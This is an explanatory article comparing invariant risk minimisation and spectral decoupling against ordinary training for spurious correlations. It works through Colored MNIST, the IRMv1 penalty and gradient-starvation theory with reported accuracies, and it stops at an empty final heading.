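# Invariant risk minimisation and spectral decoupling as remedies for spurious correlation: what the evidence shows about their gains

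## What is a spurious correlation, and what counts as a gain over ordinary training?

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM, 2019) and spectral decoupling (SD, 2020) are methods for training classifiers, machine-learning models that sort inputs such as photographs into a fixed set of labels. Both try to stop a classifier from relying on spurious correlations. A spurious correlation is a link between a cue and the right label that holds in the training data but not once the model is in use. Training data often contain such links, and a model that depends on one looks accurate during development and fails afterwards. Each method adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises. How much either improves on ordinary training depends a good deal on how one measures the improvement.

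Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, illustrate spurious correlation with cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture, and most photographs of camels show desert. A neural network can do well on such pictures by labelling green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, but this rule fails on a cow standing on a beach. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, describe the same problem in a 2018 study of pneumonia detection from chest X-rays at three American hospitals. The network had picked up on a metal token that technicians place on the patient, in a slightly different position at each hospital.

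In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal. Bell and Wang read 65 machine-learning papers on spurious correlation and found very few that relied on a formal causal definition. Researchers more often judged a correlation by whether it was relevant to the task, whether it would hold in new data, whether a human would use it, or whether using it would do harm. A correlation can be spurious by the statistical definition but not by these other criteria. The height of the tides and the brightness of the night both depend on the moon, and neither causes the other, but someone could predict tides from moonlight reasonably well.

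Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when they do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. A spurious feature is then a property of the input that predicts the label in training but not reliably in use. A core feature is a property whose relation to the label should hold wherever people use the model. A single dataset is not enough to tell the two apart, so someone has to decide, for example, that a cow on sand should still be labelled a cow.

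### Colored MNIST

The standard test bed is artificial. MNIST is an old collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues turned it into a two-way classification task, Colored MNIST, in which they set the strength of each cue themselves. They make each image in three steps:

1. Give the image a preliminary label: 0 if the digit is 0 to 4, and 1 if it is 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with a probability of 25%. The result is the final label, which the model has to predict.
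3. Choose the colour that matches the final label (red for 1, green for 0), then swap it with a probability that depends on the image's destination: 10% or 20% in the two training sets, 90% in the test set.

Colour, the spurious feature, therefore agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training set, 80% in the other and 10% in the test set. Shape, the core feature, agrees with the label 75% of the time in all three sets. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) uses the same procedure, with 30,000 images in each training set and 10,000 in the test set.

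Colour is assigned from the final label, after any flips, and this order matters. If colour were assigned from the preliminary label instead, it would agree with the final label only 70% of the time (0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25), even in the training set where colour is more reliable. Shape, which agrees 75% of the time, would then be the stronger cue, and ordinary training would no longer favour colour.

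A class is one of the labels the model can predict. Colored MNIST has two, of about equal size. An environment is a part of the data collected or built under its own conditions, and the strength of the spurious feature differs between environments. Colored MNIST has three environments, two for training and one for testing. A group is the set of examples that share both a class and a value of the spurious feature, so Colored MNIST has four: class 1 in red, class 1 in green, class 0 in red and class 0 in green.

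All four groups appear in every environment, but in different proportions. In the pooled training sets, the two groups whose colour matches the label each make up about 42.5% of the images, and the two mismatched groups about 7.5% each. In the test environment, the shares are 5% and 45%. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) calls groups where the spurious feature matches the label "majority groups" and the others "minority groups". These names describe the training data; in the Colored MNIST test environment, the minority groups make up 90% of the images.

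In real data, an environment can be a hospital, a country or a year. Splitting a dataset at random does not produce two environments, because both halves follow the same distribution. Shuffling data before training, a common practice, also discards the record of which environment each example came from. Arjovsky and colleagues note that the handwriting in MNIST came from different writers under different conditions, and that the makers of MNIST deliberately mixed the samples.

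A person also has to decide how to define the groups. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) forms them from the class and one cue at a time, although several cues can be active at once. Examples that the model gets wrong because of a second, unnoticed cue then have no group of their own.

### Why ordinary training follows colour

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It selects the model with the smallest average loss over all training examples:

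minimise (1/n) × Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f(xᵢ) is the model's output for example i, yᵢ is the label, and n is the number of examples. On Colored MNIST, ERM combines both training environments into one set of 60,000 images and doesn't use information about which environment each image came from. ERM is the baseline for every comparison that follows.

The loss is usually cross-entropy. The model produces a raw score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class; Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression* derives it from maximum likelihood. The loss is close to zero when that probability is near 1 and grows large as it approaches 0. With two classes, the model needs only one logit, h. The probability of class 1 is then 1/(1 + e⁻ʰ), so h = 0 means the two classes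 are equally likely.

Suppose a model matched the statistics of the pooled training data exactly. Colour agrees with the label 85% of the time in that data, so it contributes ln(0.85/0.15), or 1.735, to the logit. Shape agrees 75% of the time and contributes ln(0.75/0.25), or 1.099. The two contributions add because the recipe flips labels and colours independently. A red 7 gets a logit of about 2.83, a 94% probability of class 1. A red 3, whose shape points to class 0, gets 1.735 − 1.099, or about 0.64, which is still a 65% probability of class 1. When colour and shape disagree, the model follows colour, and shape only changes its confidence. This model's average cross-entropy is about 0.35, compared with 0.42 for the best model that uses colour alone and 0.56 for the best that uses shape alone. The shape model is therefore the worst of the three by the ERM criterion.

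The accuracies of three simple rules follow from the recipe:

| Rule | Training, environment 1 | Training, environment 2 | Test | Majority groups | Minority groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow colour | 90% | 80% | 10% | 100% | 0% |
| Follow shape | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Reverse colour | 10% | 20% | 90% | 0% | 100% |

The colour rule's accuracy averages 85% over the two equal training environments and falls to 10% in the test. A network can beat 85% in training only by memorising individual images. The shape rule is limited to 75% because the recipe flips a quarter of the labels, and a digit's shape doesn't show whether its label was flipped.

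Arjovsky and colleagues describe the 75% figure as the score of the optimal *invariant* model. *Gradient Starvation* (2020), which introduced SD, less exactly calls it the upper bound on the task. It is an upper bound only for models that ignore colour, since a model that reversed the colour cue would score 90% in the test without using the digits' shapes. A test score near 75% is good evidence of reliance on shape only if the model also scores about 75% in training.

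ERM favours colour here because it predicts the label better. In real images, ERM can also favour a spurious feature merely because it is easier to learn (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, 2024).

### Rare groups and rare classes

A model can also do badly on some inputs simply because their class is rare. That is a different fault, and the algebra separates the two. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, split the probability of a class y, given an input with core feature c and spurious feature a, into three factors:

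P(y | c, a) = [P(c | y) / P(c)] × [P(a | y, c) / P(a | c)] × P(y)

The first factor is the evidence from the core feature, the second is the evidence from the spurious feature, and the third is the frequency of the class. For a red 7 and class 1 in the pooled training data, the product is 1.5 × 1.26 × 0.5, which gives the 94% above. In the test environment, the second factor drops to 0.33 while the others do not change, so the correct probability is 25%. The ERM model would still output 94%. A shortage of one class would change the third factor instead.

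Real datasets often have both faults at once. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) lists the proportions for several of them. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the usual task is to tell blond hair from other hair, and gender is the spurious feature. Blond people make up 14.9% of the training images and blond men 0.9%. A rare group can also belong to a common class. Waterbirds consists of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and landbirds are the frequent class at 76.8%, yet landbirds on water are only 3.8% of the images. In MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, the three classes are equal in size, but the smallest group holds only 0.7% of the training pairs.

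Accuracy by class can hide such a group. On the pooled Colored MNIST training data, the colour rule scores 85% on each class but 0% on two of the four groups.

### What a claimed gain has to specify

Anyone who claims a gain over ERM has to state the baseline, the test distribution, and the groups or classes on which accuracy rose or fell.

The ERM baseline depends on the training settings. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained the same kind of network on Waterbirds with ERM under different settings. Accuracy on the worst group was 60.0% with standard settings, 21.3% with a strong penalty on the size of the weights, and 6.7% when they stopped training early. A new method that reached 65% would beat ERM by 5 points or 58 points, depending on which run it was compared with. A fair comparison gives ERM the same data, network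 and tuning effort as the new method.

The gain from replacing a model that uses the colour rule with one that uses the shape rule on Colored MNIST depends on the test distribution, even when the two models stay the same. The switch raises accuracy by 65 points if colour agrees with the label in 10% of test images, and by 25 points if colour is uninformative and agrees in half of them. On new images with the training mix, it lowers accuracy by 10 points.

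In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found that the best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, an image benchmark with many more classes and backgrounds. They judged that spurious correlation was not the main source of difficulty on NICO++. The two benchmarks therefore probably measure different things, and a gain on one is weak evidence of a gain on the other.

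It also matters which groups gain. Average accuracy weights each group by its size, so a small group barely affects it. A CelebA model could misclassify every blond man and no one else, and still score about 99%. With standard settings, the ERM model that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues trained on CelebA scored 94.8% on average but 41.1% on its worst group. It correctly classified at least 99.9% of the training images in every group, so training accuracy did not reveal this failure either.

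Average error can even fall while error on the worst group rises. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues steadily widened a network trained on CelebA, giving the small groups extra weight in training. Average test error fell, but error on the worst group rose from 25.6% to more than 60%.

Average accuracy also depends on the group proportions used to calculate it. The Waterbirds training set matches bird to background in 95% of images, but the test set puts half of each class on each background. A model that used only the background would average 95% with the training proportions and 50% with the test proportions. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) uses the training proportions. Other papers may not, and averages calculated in these two ways are not comparable.

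One response is to judge methods by their accuracy on the minority groups. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) does this because a model can reach high accuracy on the majority groups using the spurious feature alone. But minority accuracy alone has the opposite weakness, since the reverse-colour rule scores 100% on it. The paper also reports majority accuracy, which is safer because readers can then see whether a gain in one group came with a loss in another.

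All of this assumes that someone has labelled the groups. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a model that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one, was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a chest drain and 0.77 for those without. A chest drain is the treatment for pneumothorax, and 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had one. The model therefore did worse on untreated patients, whose condition can kill them. The researchers found this gap only after a radiologist had reviewed the model's errors and labelled the drains by hand.

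## How does invariant risk minimisation try to remove spurious features?

In the Colored MNIST training data, colour predicts the label more strongly in one of the two environments than in the other, while shape predicts it equally well in both. This difference is the only sign that colour is the less reliable cue, and ERM cannot use it because it pools the data. IRM keeps the environments separate and looks for features that have the same relation to the label in each, in the hope that this relation will also hold in new environments.

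### The two-level problem

Arjovsky and colleagues divide a model into two parts. A representation, Φ, turns the input into features, and a classifier, w, turns those features into a prediction. If Rₑ stands for the average loss in environment e, IRM is the following problem:

minimise over Φ and w: Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ)

subject to: in every training environment e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower loss than w

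The notation w∘Φ means "apply Φ, then w". If the environments are equal in size, the first line alone is ERM, and invariant risk minimisation adds the constraint in the second line. Suppose Φ passes on only the colour of a Colored MNIST image. The best classifier then gives a red image a 90% probability of class 1 in one environment and 80% in the other, so no single w is best in both. If Φ passes on only the shape, the best classifier gives the class indicated by the shape a 75% probability in both environments, so one w satisfies the constraint. A Φ that passes on nothing also satisfies it, because the best prediction is then 50% in every environment, but the loss in the first line rules that solution out.

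Lopez-Paz, one of the four people who proposed IRM, restates the constraint in terms of probability in *Against All Likelihood* (2026). With cross-entropy loss and no limit on the form of w, the label must be independent of the environment given Φ(x). This means that once Φ(x) is known, the hospital or country an example came from gives no further information about its label.

The problem has two levels because checking the constraint means finding the best classifier in each environment. Training would have to repeat that search every time Φ changed, which is impractical for a neural network, so Arjovsky and colleagues proposed an approximation called IRMv1. They motivated it with a small regression problem.

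### A linear example

The task is to predict a number Y from two inputs, X1 and X2. Three lines generate the data:

X1 = noise of variance s

Y = X1 + noise of variance s

X2 = Y + noise of variance 1

X1 causes Y, which causes X2. Each environment has its own value of s. The paper uses 10 and 20, but this example uses 1 and 4 to make the arithmetic easier.

With one input, the least-squares coefficient is the input's covariance with Y divided by the input's variance. For X1 this is s/s, which is 1 in every environment. For X2 it is 2s/(2s + 1), which changes with s. The coefficients come out as follows:

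| Inputs used | s = 1 | s = 4 | Both pooled equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X2 only | 2/3 | 8/9 | 5/6 |
| X1 and X2 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.20 and 0.80 | 0.29 and 0.71 |

ERM uses both inputs and puts most of the weight on X2. This minimises the mean squared error on the pooled data, which is 0.71, compared with 2.5 for the rule that uses X1 alone. In a new environment with s = 0.1, however, the ERM rule has an error of 0.52 and the X1 rule 0.10. Arjovsky and colleagues also consider an environment that sets X2 to a million regardless of Y. The ERM rule's predictions would then be off by about 700,000, while the X1 rule's predictions would be unaffected.

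### From the constraint to IRMv1

To turn the constraint into something gradient descent can handle, Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty on how far w is from optimal in each environment. The obvious measure, the squared distance between w and the environment's own best classifier, fails in the linear example because it grows without limit as training approaches the right answer. Suppose Φ passes on X1 and c times X2, and w uses only the first, with weights (1, 0). In the environment with s = 1, the best weights are 0.5 and 0.5/c. The squared distance is about 2,500 at c = 0.01, but it is zero at c = 0, where X2 has disappeared and w is optimal.

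"Invariant Risk Minimization" instead measures how far the classifier w violates the equations that define the least-squares solution. This penalty is smooth, and it is zero exactly when w is optimal. However, halving the representation Φ and doubling w cuts the penalty to a quarter without changing any prediction, and repeating this drives the penalty towards zero.

Fixing w closes the loophole. It costs nothing in principle, because Φ can absorb any invertible change to w. For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues proved that it is enough to fix w at the single number 1. Φ then produces the whole prediction, which in two-way classification is the logit, and multiplying by w = 1 changes nothing. They call w a "dummy" classifier; its only purpose is to let them take a derivative. For a general loss, the result is IRMv1:

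minimise over Φ: Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ × (dRₑ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ]

When Φ is held fixed and its output is multiplied by w, the loss in one environment depends only on w. For squared error and cross-entropy, the loss is convex in w, so its slope is zero only at the minimum. The derivative at w = 1 therefore tests whether the output is optimally scaled for that environment. If it is zero, no rescaling would lower the loss. If it is negative, the outputs are too small, and if it is positive, they are too large. *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Choe, Ham and Park, 2020) describes the penalty as a measure of how much locally scaling Φ could improve it.

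This test is weaker than the original constraint because it considers only rescaling, which is one of many ways to change a classifier. Later proofs showed that a model can pass the test while still using the spurious feature.

With more than two classes, Arjovsky and colleagues multiply all logits by the same w, while Choe and colleagues give each class its own multiplier. Training estimates the derivative from small random batches of data. Squaring one noisy estimate would overstate the penalty on average, so the original method instead multiplies estimates from two separate batches.

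### The penalty in numbers

For squared error, the derivative at w = 1 is 2 × (E[Φ²] − E[ΦY]), where E stands for the average over the environment. In the linear example:

- **Φ = X1.** Both averages equal s, so the penalty is zero in both environments.
- **Φ = (2/3)X2, s = 1.** Both averages equal 4/3, and the penalty is again zero.
- **Φ = (2/3)X2, s = 4.** The averages are 4 and 16/3. The derivative is −8/3 and the penalty is 64/9, or about 7.1. The negative sign shows that the coefficient is too small for this environment, where the best value is 8/9.

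If s = 1 were the only environment, the penalty would not separate X1 from X2. With both environments, exactly two linear rules have zero penalty in each. One uses X1 alone with coefficient 1, and the other always predicts zero. The X1 rule has errors of 1 and 4 in the two environments, and the constant rule has errors of 2 and 8, so the loss term favours the X1 rule. However, the penalty is not convex, so training may settle on a poor solution if it starts in the wrong place.

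The weight λ sets how much invariance matters relative to accuracy in training. At λ = 0, the penalty has no effect. The ERM rule from the table has a total loss of 1.43 over the two environments and a total penalty of 0.75, while the X1 rule has a loss of 5 and no penalty. The X1 rule therefore scores better than the ERM rule once λ exceeds about 4.8. But intermediate rules can score better than either, so the influence of X2 fades only gradually as λ rises. At λ = 1,000, the best rule still gives X2 a coefficient of about 0.1. The sample code in the IRM paper multiplies the loss by 0.00001 and leaves the penalty unscaled, which is equivalent to setting λ to 100,000.

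Even with a large λ, the IRMv1 penalty has little effect at the start of training. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) analyses a model whose coefficient is the product of two trainable weights. In that model, the leading term of the penalty is fourth order in the weights, but the loss has a second-order term, so the penalty has little influence on the weights when they are close to zero.

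### The original experiments

Arjovsky and colleagues first tested IRMv1 on a larger version of the linear example, with ten inputs that caused the target and ten that were effects of it. They used three training environments and eight variants of the data, some of which mixed the inputs together or added a hidden variable that influenced both inputs and target. IRMv1 recovered the true coefficients more accurately than ERM in all eight variants, and in most its error was orders of magnitude smaller.

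On Colored MNIST, they trained small neural networks ten times with each method and reported the average accuracy:

| Training method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Shape rule (theoretical best without colour) | 75% | 75% |

IRMv1 scored 49.8 points higher than ERM in the test environment and 16.6 points lower in the training environments. The network trained on grey images never saw the colours, so its score indicates what such a network can achieve from shape alone. IRMv1 came within about 6 points of that score.

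The paper doesn't give accuracy by group, but the two columns allow a rough estimate because the groups make up known shares of each environment. By this estimate, the IRMv1 model was right on about 72% of images whose colour matched the label and about 66% of the others. For ERM, the figures were close to 100% and 8%. IRMv1 therefore lowered accuracy by nearly 30 points on matched images and raised it by nearly 60 on mismatched ones. The test average rose so much because mismatched images make up 90% of the test environment.

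The 6-point difference between the IRMv1 model's two estimated accuracies suggests that it still used colour a little. Arjovsky and colleagues also found a slight sign of this when they plotted, for each environment, the share of class 1 among images with the same logit. The curves lay closer together than under ERM but separated at extreme logits. They suspected that there were too few images in that range to estimate the penalty well.

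The penalty is small here, so it needs a large weight λ to favour the shape model. The model from the previous section that matches the pooled statistics exactly, using both colour and shape, has a penalty of only 0.0067 summed over the two environments. Its summed loss is 0.42 lower than that of the best shape model, so the shape model scores better only if λ is above about 62.

### What the method requires

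IRM needs to know which environment each training example belongs to, but it does not need labels for the spurious feature itself. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) point out in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* that IRM, unlike some competing methods, does not assume the spurious feature is easier to learn than the core feature. The spurious feature's relation to the label must, however, differ between the training environments. If the environments are statistically identical, IRM falls back to ERM.

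Choe and colleagues measured how much the training environments have to differ. They kept colour's average agreement with the label at 80% and varied the gap in that agreement between the two environments. IRMv1 beat ERM on the test set with any gap, and beat random guessing once the gap reached 5 percentage points. With wider gaps, its accuracy rose towards the 70.6% of their grey-image network.

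The core feature's relation to the label, by contrast, should be the same in every environment. In a second experiment, Choe and colleagues kept a 10-point gap between environments for colour and also made shape unstable, by flipping more labels in one environment than in the other. A 5-point gap in the share of flipped labels did not reduce test accuracy (70.4%, against 66.2% with no gap). At 10 points, where shape was exactly as unstable as colour, accuracy was close to 50%, and with larger gaps it fell towards ERM's. So IRMv1 favours whichever feature varies less across the training environments, even if a person would not call it the core feature.

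The number of environments needed is less clear. Arjovsky and colleagues proved, for linear models, that invariance across the training environments extends to all environments if there are more than d − r + d/r training environments and they differ enough. Here d is the number of inputs and r is the number of dimensions the representation keeps. With 20 inputs and ten dimensions, that means more than 12 environments, although their experiment with 20 inputs succeeded with three. They could not prove a similar result for nonlinear models such as neural networks.

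There is also no general method for choosing the environments. Splitting the data by an arbitrary variable can make the environments differ, but Arjovsky and colleagues warn that it can also create new spurious correlations and destroy the stable relation that IRM is supposed to find. Lopez-Paz still considers the lack of a general method a central obstacle.

### Variants and the present statement of the aim

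Risk extrapolation (REx) replaces the gradient penalty with a simpler one. Its main version, V-REx, penalises the variance of the average loss across environments. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020), V-REx scored 68.7% on the Colored MNIST test set, close to IRMv1's 66.9%, though the comparison includes a note about results tuned on the test set. V-REx did better than IRMv1 when the mix of classes, digits or shades also differed between environments. It does badly when some environments are noisier than others. In the linear example, the X1 rule has an error of 1 in one environment and 4 in the other, so V-REx would penalise it even though it is the rule IRM is meant to find.

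*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* gives each environment its own classifier and uses their average to make predictions. Training updates the classifiers in turn, each to lower the loss in its own environment. The paper proves, under mild conditions, that the points where none of them can improve any further correspond exactly to the invariant predictors. On Colored MNIST, the best version trained more steadily than IRMv1 but was not more accurate. It reached 59.9% in the test environment, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points over ten runs, while IRMv1 reached 62.8% with a standard deviation of 9.6 points.

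Lopez-Paz now summarises the aim as an "Invariance Principle", also the subject of a book, *The Invariance Principle*: "Frame your question so its answer matches across situations." In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz concedes that the evidence for IRM as a better alternative to ERM "was limited". The paper attributes this partly to the difficulty of the optimisation, which required approximations such as IRMv1, and partly to the labels, since a single class label carries very little information about how a model reached its answer. It proposes looking for invariance in the written answers of language models instead, by asking the same question in several contexts and keeping what the answers have in common. This proposal is still a sketch, and the paper reports no experiments on it.

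## How does spectral decoupling try to reduce reliance on spurious features?

IRM compares environments to identify which feature is unreliable. Spectral decoupling (SD) trains on the pooled data, as ERM does, and addresses a different problem. According to *Gradient Starvation*, a network trained with cross-entropy often relies on a single feature because learning that feature removes the training signal for the others. If the core feature is among those others, the network may hardly learn it. SD adds a penalty on large logits to keep the signal from fading.

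### How one feature starves another

In a two-class problem, an example's margin, m, is its logit multiplied by +1 if it belongs to class 1 and by −1 if it does not, so m is positive when the model is right. The cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and its slope has size 1/(1 + eᵐ). This slope scales the example's contribution to updates of the network's weights. It is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and 0.0067 at a margin of 5. Once one feature has raised an example's margin from 0 to 5, the example therefore contributes only about 1/75 as strongly to learning any other feature.

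*Gradient Starvation* illustrates this with "two moons", two interlocking crescents of points in a plane, one for each class. In the first arrangement, no straight line separates the crescents, and a small network learned a curved boundary that used both horizontal and vertical position. Shifting the points slightly opens a gap of 0.1 between the classes, so that horizontal position alone can separate them. The network then used only horizontal position, and its boundary passed very close to some of the points. Longer training did not restore the curve, nor did weight decay (a penalty on the size of the weights), dropout, batch normalisation or a different optimiser. With SD, the boundary curved again and stayed further from the points.

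Neither feature in this example is spurious, so the example shows only that a network can stop learning a useful feature because another one already classifies the training data.

Researchers have since applied the term more loosely to language models. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) uses it to describe fine-tuning in which common, easy words take up most of the training signal and leave little for the rare words that matter more.

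### The starvation theorem

The theorem behind the picture rests on three simplifying assumptions:

1. The network is very wide. Its parameters then barely move during training, and its logits are close to a linear function of them. Theorists call this the neural tangent kernel regime.
2. There are two classes.
3. Only two features interact.

Under the first assumption, the margins of all n training examples are Aθ. Here θ is the change in the parameters since the start of training, and row i of the matrix A contains the derivatives of example i's margin with respect to each parameter. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into three factors:

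A = U S Vᵀ

Each column of V is a direction in parameter space, which is what "feature" means in this theory. The matching column of U gives the amount and sign of the feature in each example. The matching entry of S, written s, is the feature's strength, which is how far the margins move when the parameters move one step in that direction. The network's response to a feature, z, is the sum of the margins, each weighted by the amount of the feature in that example. A feature in this sense need not be something a person would name, such as colour or shape, and one direction may mix the two.

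Feature 1 starves feature 2 if strengthening feature 1 lowers the network's final response to feature 2. The theorem shows that this happens under cross-entropy with weight decay whenever feature 1 is the stronger of the two and the features are coupled, meaning that they occur in the same examples. The proof assumes that the coupling is small.

The paper also gives a toy case with two training examples, in which the coupling is not small. The examples carry feature 1 with weights 0.8 and 0.6, and feature 2 with weights −0.6 and 0.8. The strength of feature 1 rises from 2 to 6, while that of feature 2 stays at 2. Solving the equations with a weight-decay coefficient of 1 shows the network's response to feature 1 rising from 1.5 to 3.6 and its response to feature 2 falling by about a quarter, from 0.21 to 0.16, even though feature 2 has not changed.

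### From weight decay to a penalty on logits

With weight decay, training minimises

Σᵢ log(1 + e^(−mᵢ)) + (λ/2) × ‖θ‖²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. At the minimum, the margins satisfy

mᵢ = (1/λ) × Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ σ(−mⱼ), with K = U S² Uᵀ

The entry Kᵢⱼ measures how much a parameter change that helps example j also helps example i. Because K has nonzero entries off its diagonal, each example's margin depends on the others, and this coupling allows gradient starvation. The strengths in S determine how strong the coupling is.

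SD replaces the penalty on the parameters with a penalty on the logits. A squared logit equals a squared margin, so the loss becomes

Σᵢ log(1 + e^(−mᵢ)) + (λ/2) × Σᵢ mᵢ²

*Gradient Starvation* works out the effect in an equivalent "dual" problem. The new penalty puts S⁻² next to S² there, and U S² S⁻² Uᵀ is simply the identity matrix. A more direct route leads to the same place. At the minimum of the SD loss, the rows of A, each multiplied by λmᵢ − σ(−mᵢ), must add up to zero. If the rows are linearly independent, which requires at least as many parameters as examples, every multiplier must be zero. Each example then satisfies the same equation:

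σ(−m) = λm

The equation no longer contains K or the strengths of the features. Its left side falls as m grows and its right side rises, so it has exactly one solution, and every training example ends at the same finite margin. For λ = 0.1, m is about 1.6, which gives the correct class a probability of 84%. For λ = 0.01, m is about 3.4 and the probability is 97%. In the toy case above, the response to feature 2 is now 0.2 × m, however strong feature 1 becomes.

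Equal margins could help rare examples by reducing the model's reliance on the spurious feature. Suppose the core feature adds b to every margin, while the spurious feature adds c in the majority groups and subtracts c in the minority groups. The margins are then b + c and b − c, which are equal only when c is zero. Under ERM, a larger c lowers the loss on the many majority examples, because that loss keeps falling as the margin grows. Under SD, reducing c lowers the loss on majority examples whose margin is above the target margin m and on minority examples whose margin is below it.

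The equation fixes the margins on the training data but not which features produce them. A large network can therefore also equalise the margins by memorising details unique to each minority image and using them to add the missing 2c. All training margins would then be equal, but new minority images would still have a margin of b − c.

SD is also closely related to squared error, an older loss. In the linearised network, gradient descent on squared error with targets of +m and −m ends at the same function as SD. *Gradient Starvation* argues against using squared error for classification because some cats have more cat-like features than others, which makes it hard to choose a good target. But in the linearised network, plain SD also gives all examples targets of the same size.

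### SD and IRM on Colored MNIST

The original experiment compares the methods on Colored MNIST. SD and ERM used the same network and learning rate, while IRM (the IRMv1 version) used its own published settings. The accuracies are averages over ten runs. The last two columns are rough estimates calculated from the first two and the known share of each group.

| Method | Training | Test | Colour matches label (estimate) | Colour does not match (estimate) |
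|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 91.1% | 23.7% | near 100% | 15% |
| IRM | 70.5% | 67.1% | 71% | 67% |
| SD | 70.0% | 68.4% | 70% | 68% |

SD scored 44.7 points above ERM in the test environment and 21.1 points below it in training. By the estimates, it gained more than 50 points on the mismatched images and lost about 30 on the matched ones. SD performed about as well as IRM, with a difference within the variation between runs, and did so without environment labels.

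To find out what the networks had learned, the same paper tested them on four versions of the test images:

- **Grey digits** show shape without colour.
- **Coloured digits** show both, with colour mostly pointing to the wrong class.
- **Grey blanks** show neither.
- **Coloured blanks** show colour alone, again mostly pointing to the wrong class.

On coloured blanks, ERM and SD both scored 9.4%, almost exactly what the colour rule would score, so both networks had learned colour. IRM ignored colour, so it scored 49.6%, about what guessing would score. ERM and SD differed in confidence, measured here by the entropy of the predicted probabilities, where zero means complete certainty. ERM's entropy was 0.00 and SD's was 0.41. If these values are in nats (natural-logarithm units), 0.41 corresponds to a confidence of about 86%, close to the 85% of training images in which colour agrees with the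 label.

This difference in confidence affected accuracy on the coloured digits, where ERM scored 23.9% and SD 67.2%. In the SD network, shape usually overrode colour when the two disagreed. SD therefore kept colour as a feature here and added shape to compete with it, whereas IRM removed colour. An SD model could still fail on images in which colour is clear and shape is hard to read.

### Why the derivation does not explain this result

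The theory predicts the same positive margin for every training example, and therefore a training accuracy of 100%. SD's training accuracy on Colored MNIST was 70.0%, so 30% of the training images had a negative margin and the trained network was far from the solution in the derivation.

The penalty does not favour shape on this dataset either. If each image is reduced to a colour and a shape, SD at λ = 0.1 lowers the loss-minimising logit for a red 3 from 0.64 to 0.44, which still predicts class 1, the class its colour indicates. For any λ, the penalty pulls logits towards zero but cannot push them past it, so a model that minimised the SD loss with these two cues would still follow colour and score 10% in the test environment. Its relative reliance on colour would even increase, since colour contributes 1.58 times as much to the logit as shape without the penalty and 1.92 times as much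 at λ = 0.1.

The 68.4% must therefore result from how training proceeds, which the formula for the minimum does not describe. The penalty took effect only after 450 steps, about when ordinary overfitting set in. The search that chose this step used the test environment, as did the tuning of the other methods. *Gradient Starvation* describes the result as a test of how far SD can control which features a network learns, and acknowledges that the mechanism needs more theoretical work.

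The paper also tested SD on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. The test images came in two versions, the originals and copies with small changes computed to mislead the network. These are the averages over ten runs:

| Dataset | ERM, original | SD, original | ERM, altered | SD, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.8% | 92.9% | 30.1% | 67.7% |
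| CIFAR-100 | 69.2% | 70.5% | 14.3% | 24.9% |

SD gained 37.6 points on the altered CIFAR-10 images and 10.6 on the altered CIFAR-100 images, without doing worse on the originals. These gains support the idea from the two-moons example that SD puts the boundary further from the data. They are weak evidence about spurious correlation, because the altered images do not reverse a cue that was reliable in training, and we can't tell from the averages which classes gained.

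### Starvation can also protect

The SD loss needs no environment or group labels, but it doesn't identify which feature is spurious. The method is based only on the assumption that some features are much stronger than others and that the weaker ones should have more influence. If the strong feature is the core one, strengthening the weak ones may do harm.

*Gradient Starvation* suggests that starvation can help when training and test data share the same dominant feature, because it keeps the network from learning weaker features that would lead to overfitting. It does harm when the dominant feature stops being predictive in the test data. The paper illustrates this with a book of chess positions in which a red arrow marks the best move. A network can answer every training question by following the arrows, and once it does, training no longer pushes it to learn chess. On this view, learning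 the arrows is not a problem in itself if the network also learns chess. That fits what SD did with colour, but when the two cues conflict, the network's prediction still depends on which one it weights more heavily.

### Equal margins as an explanation

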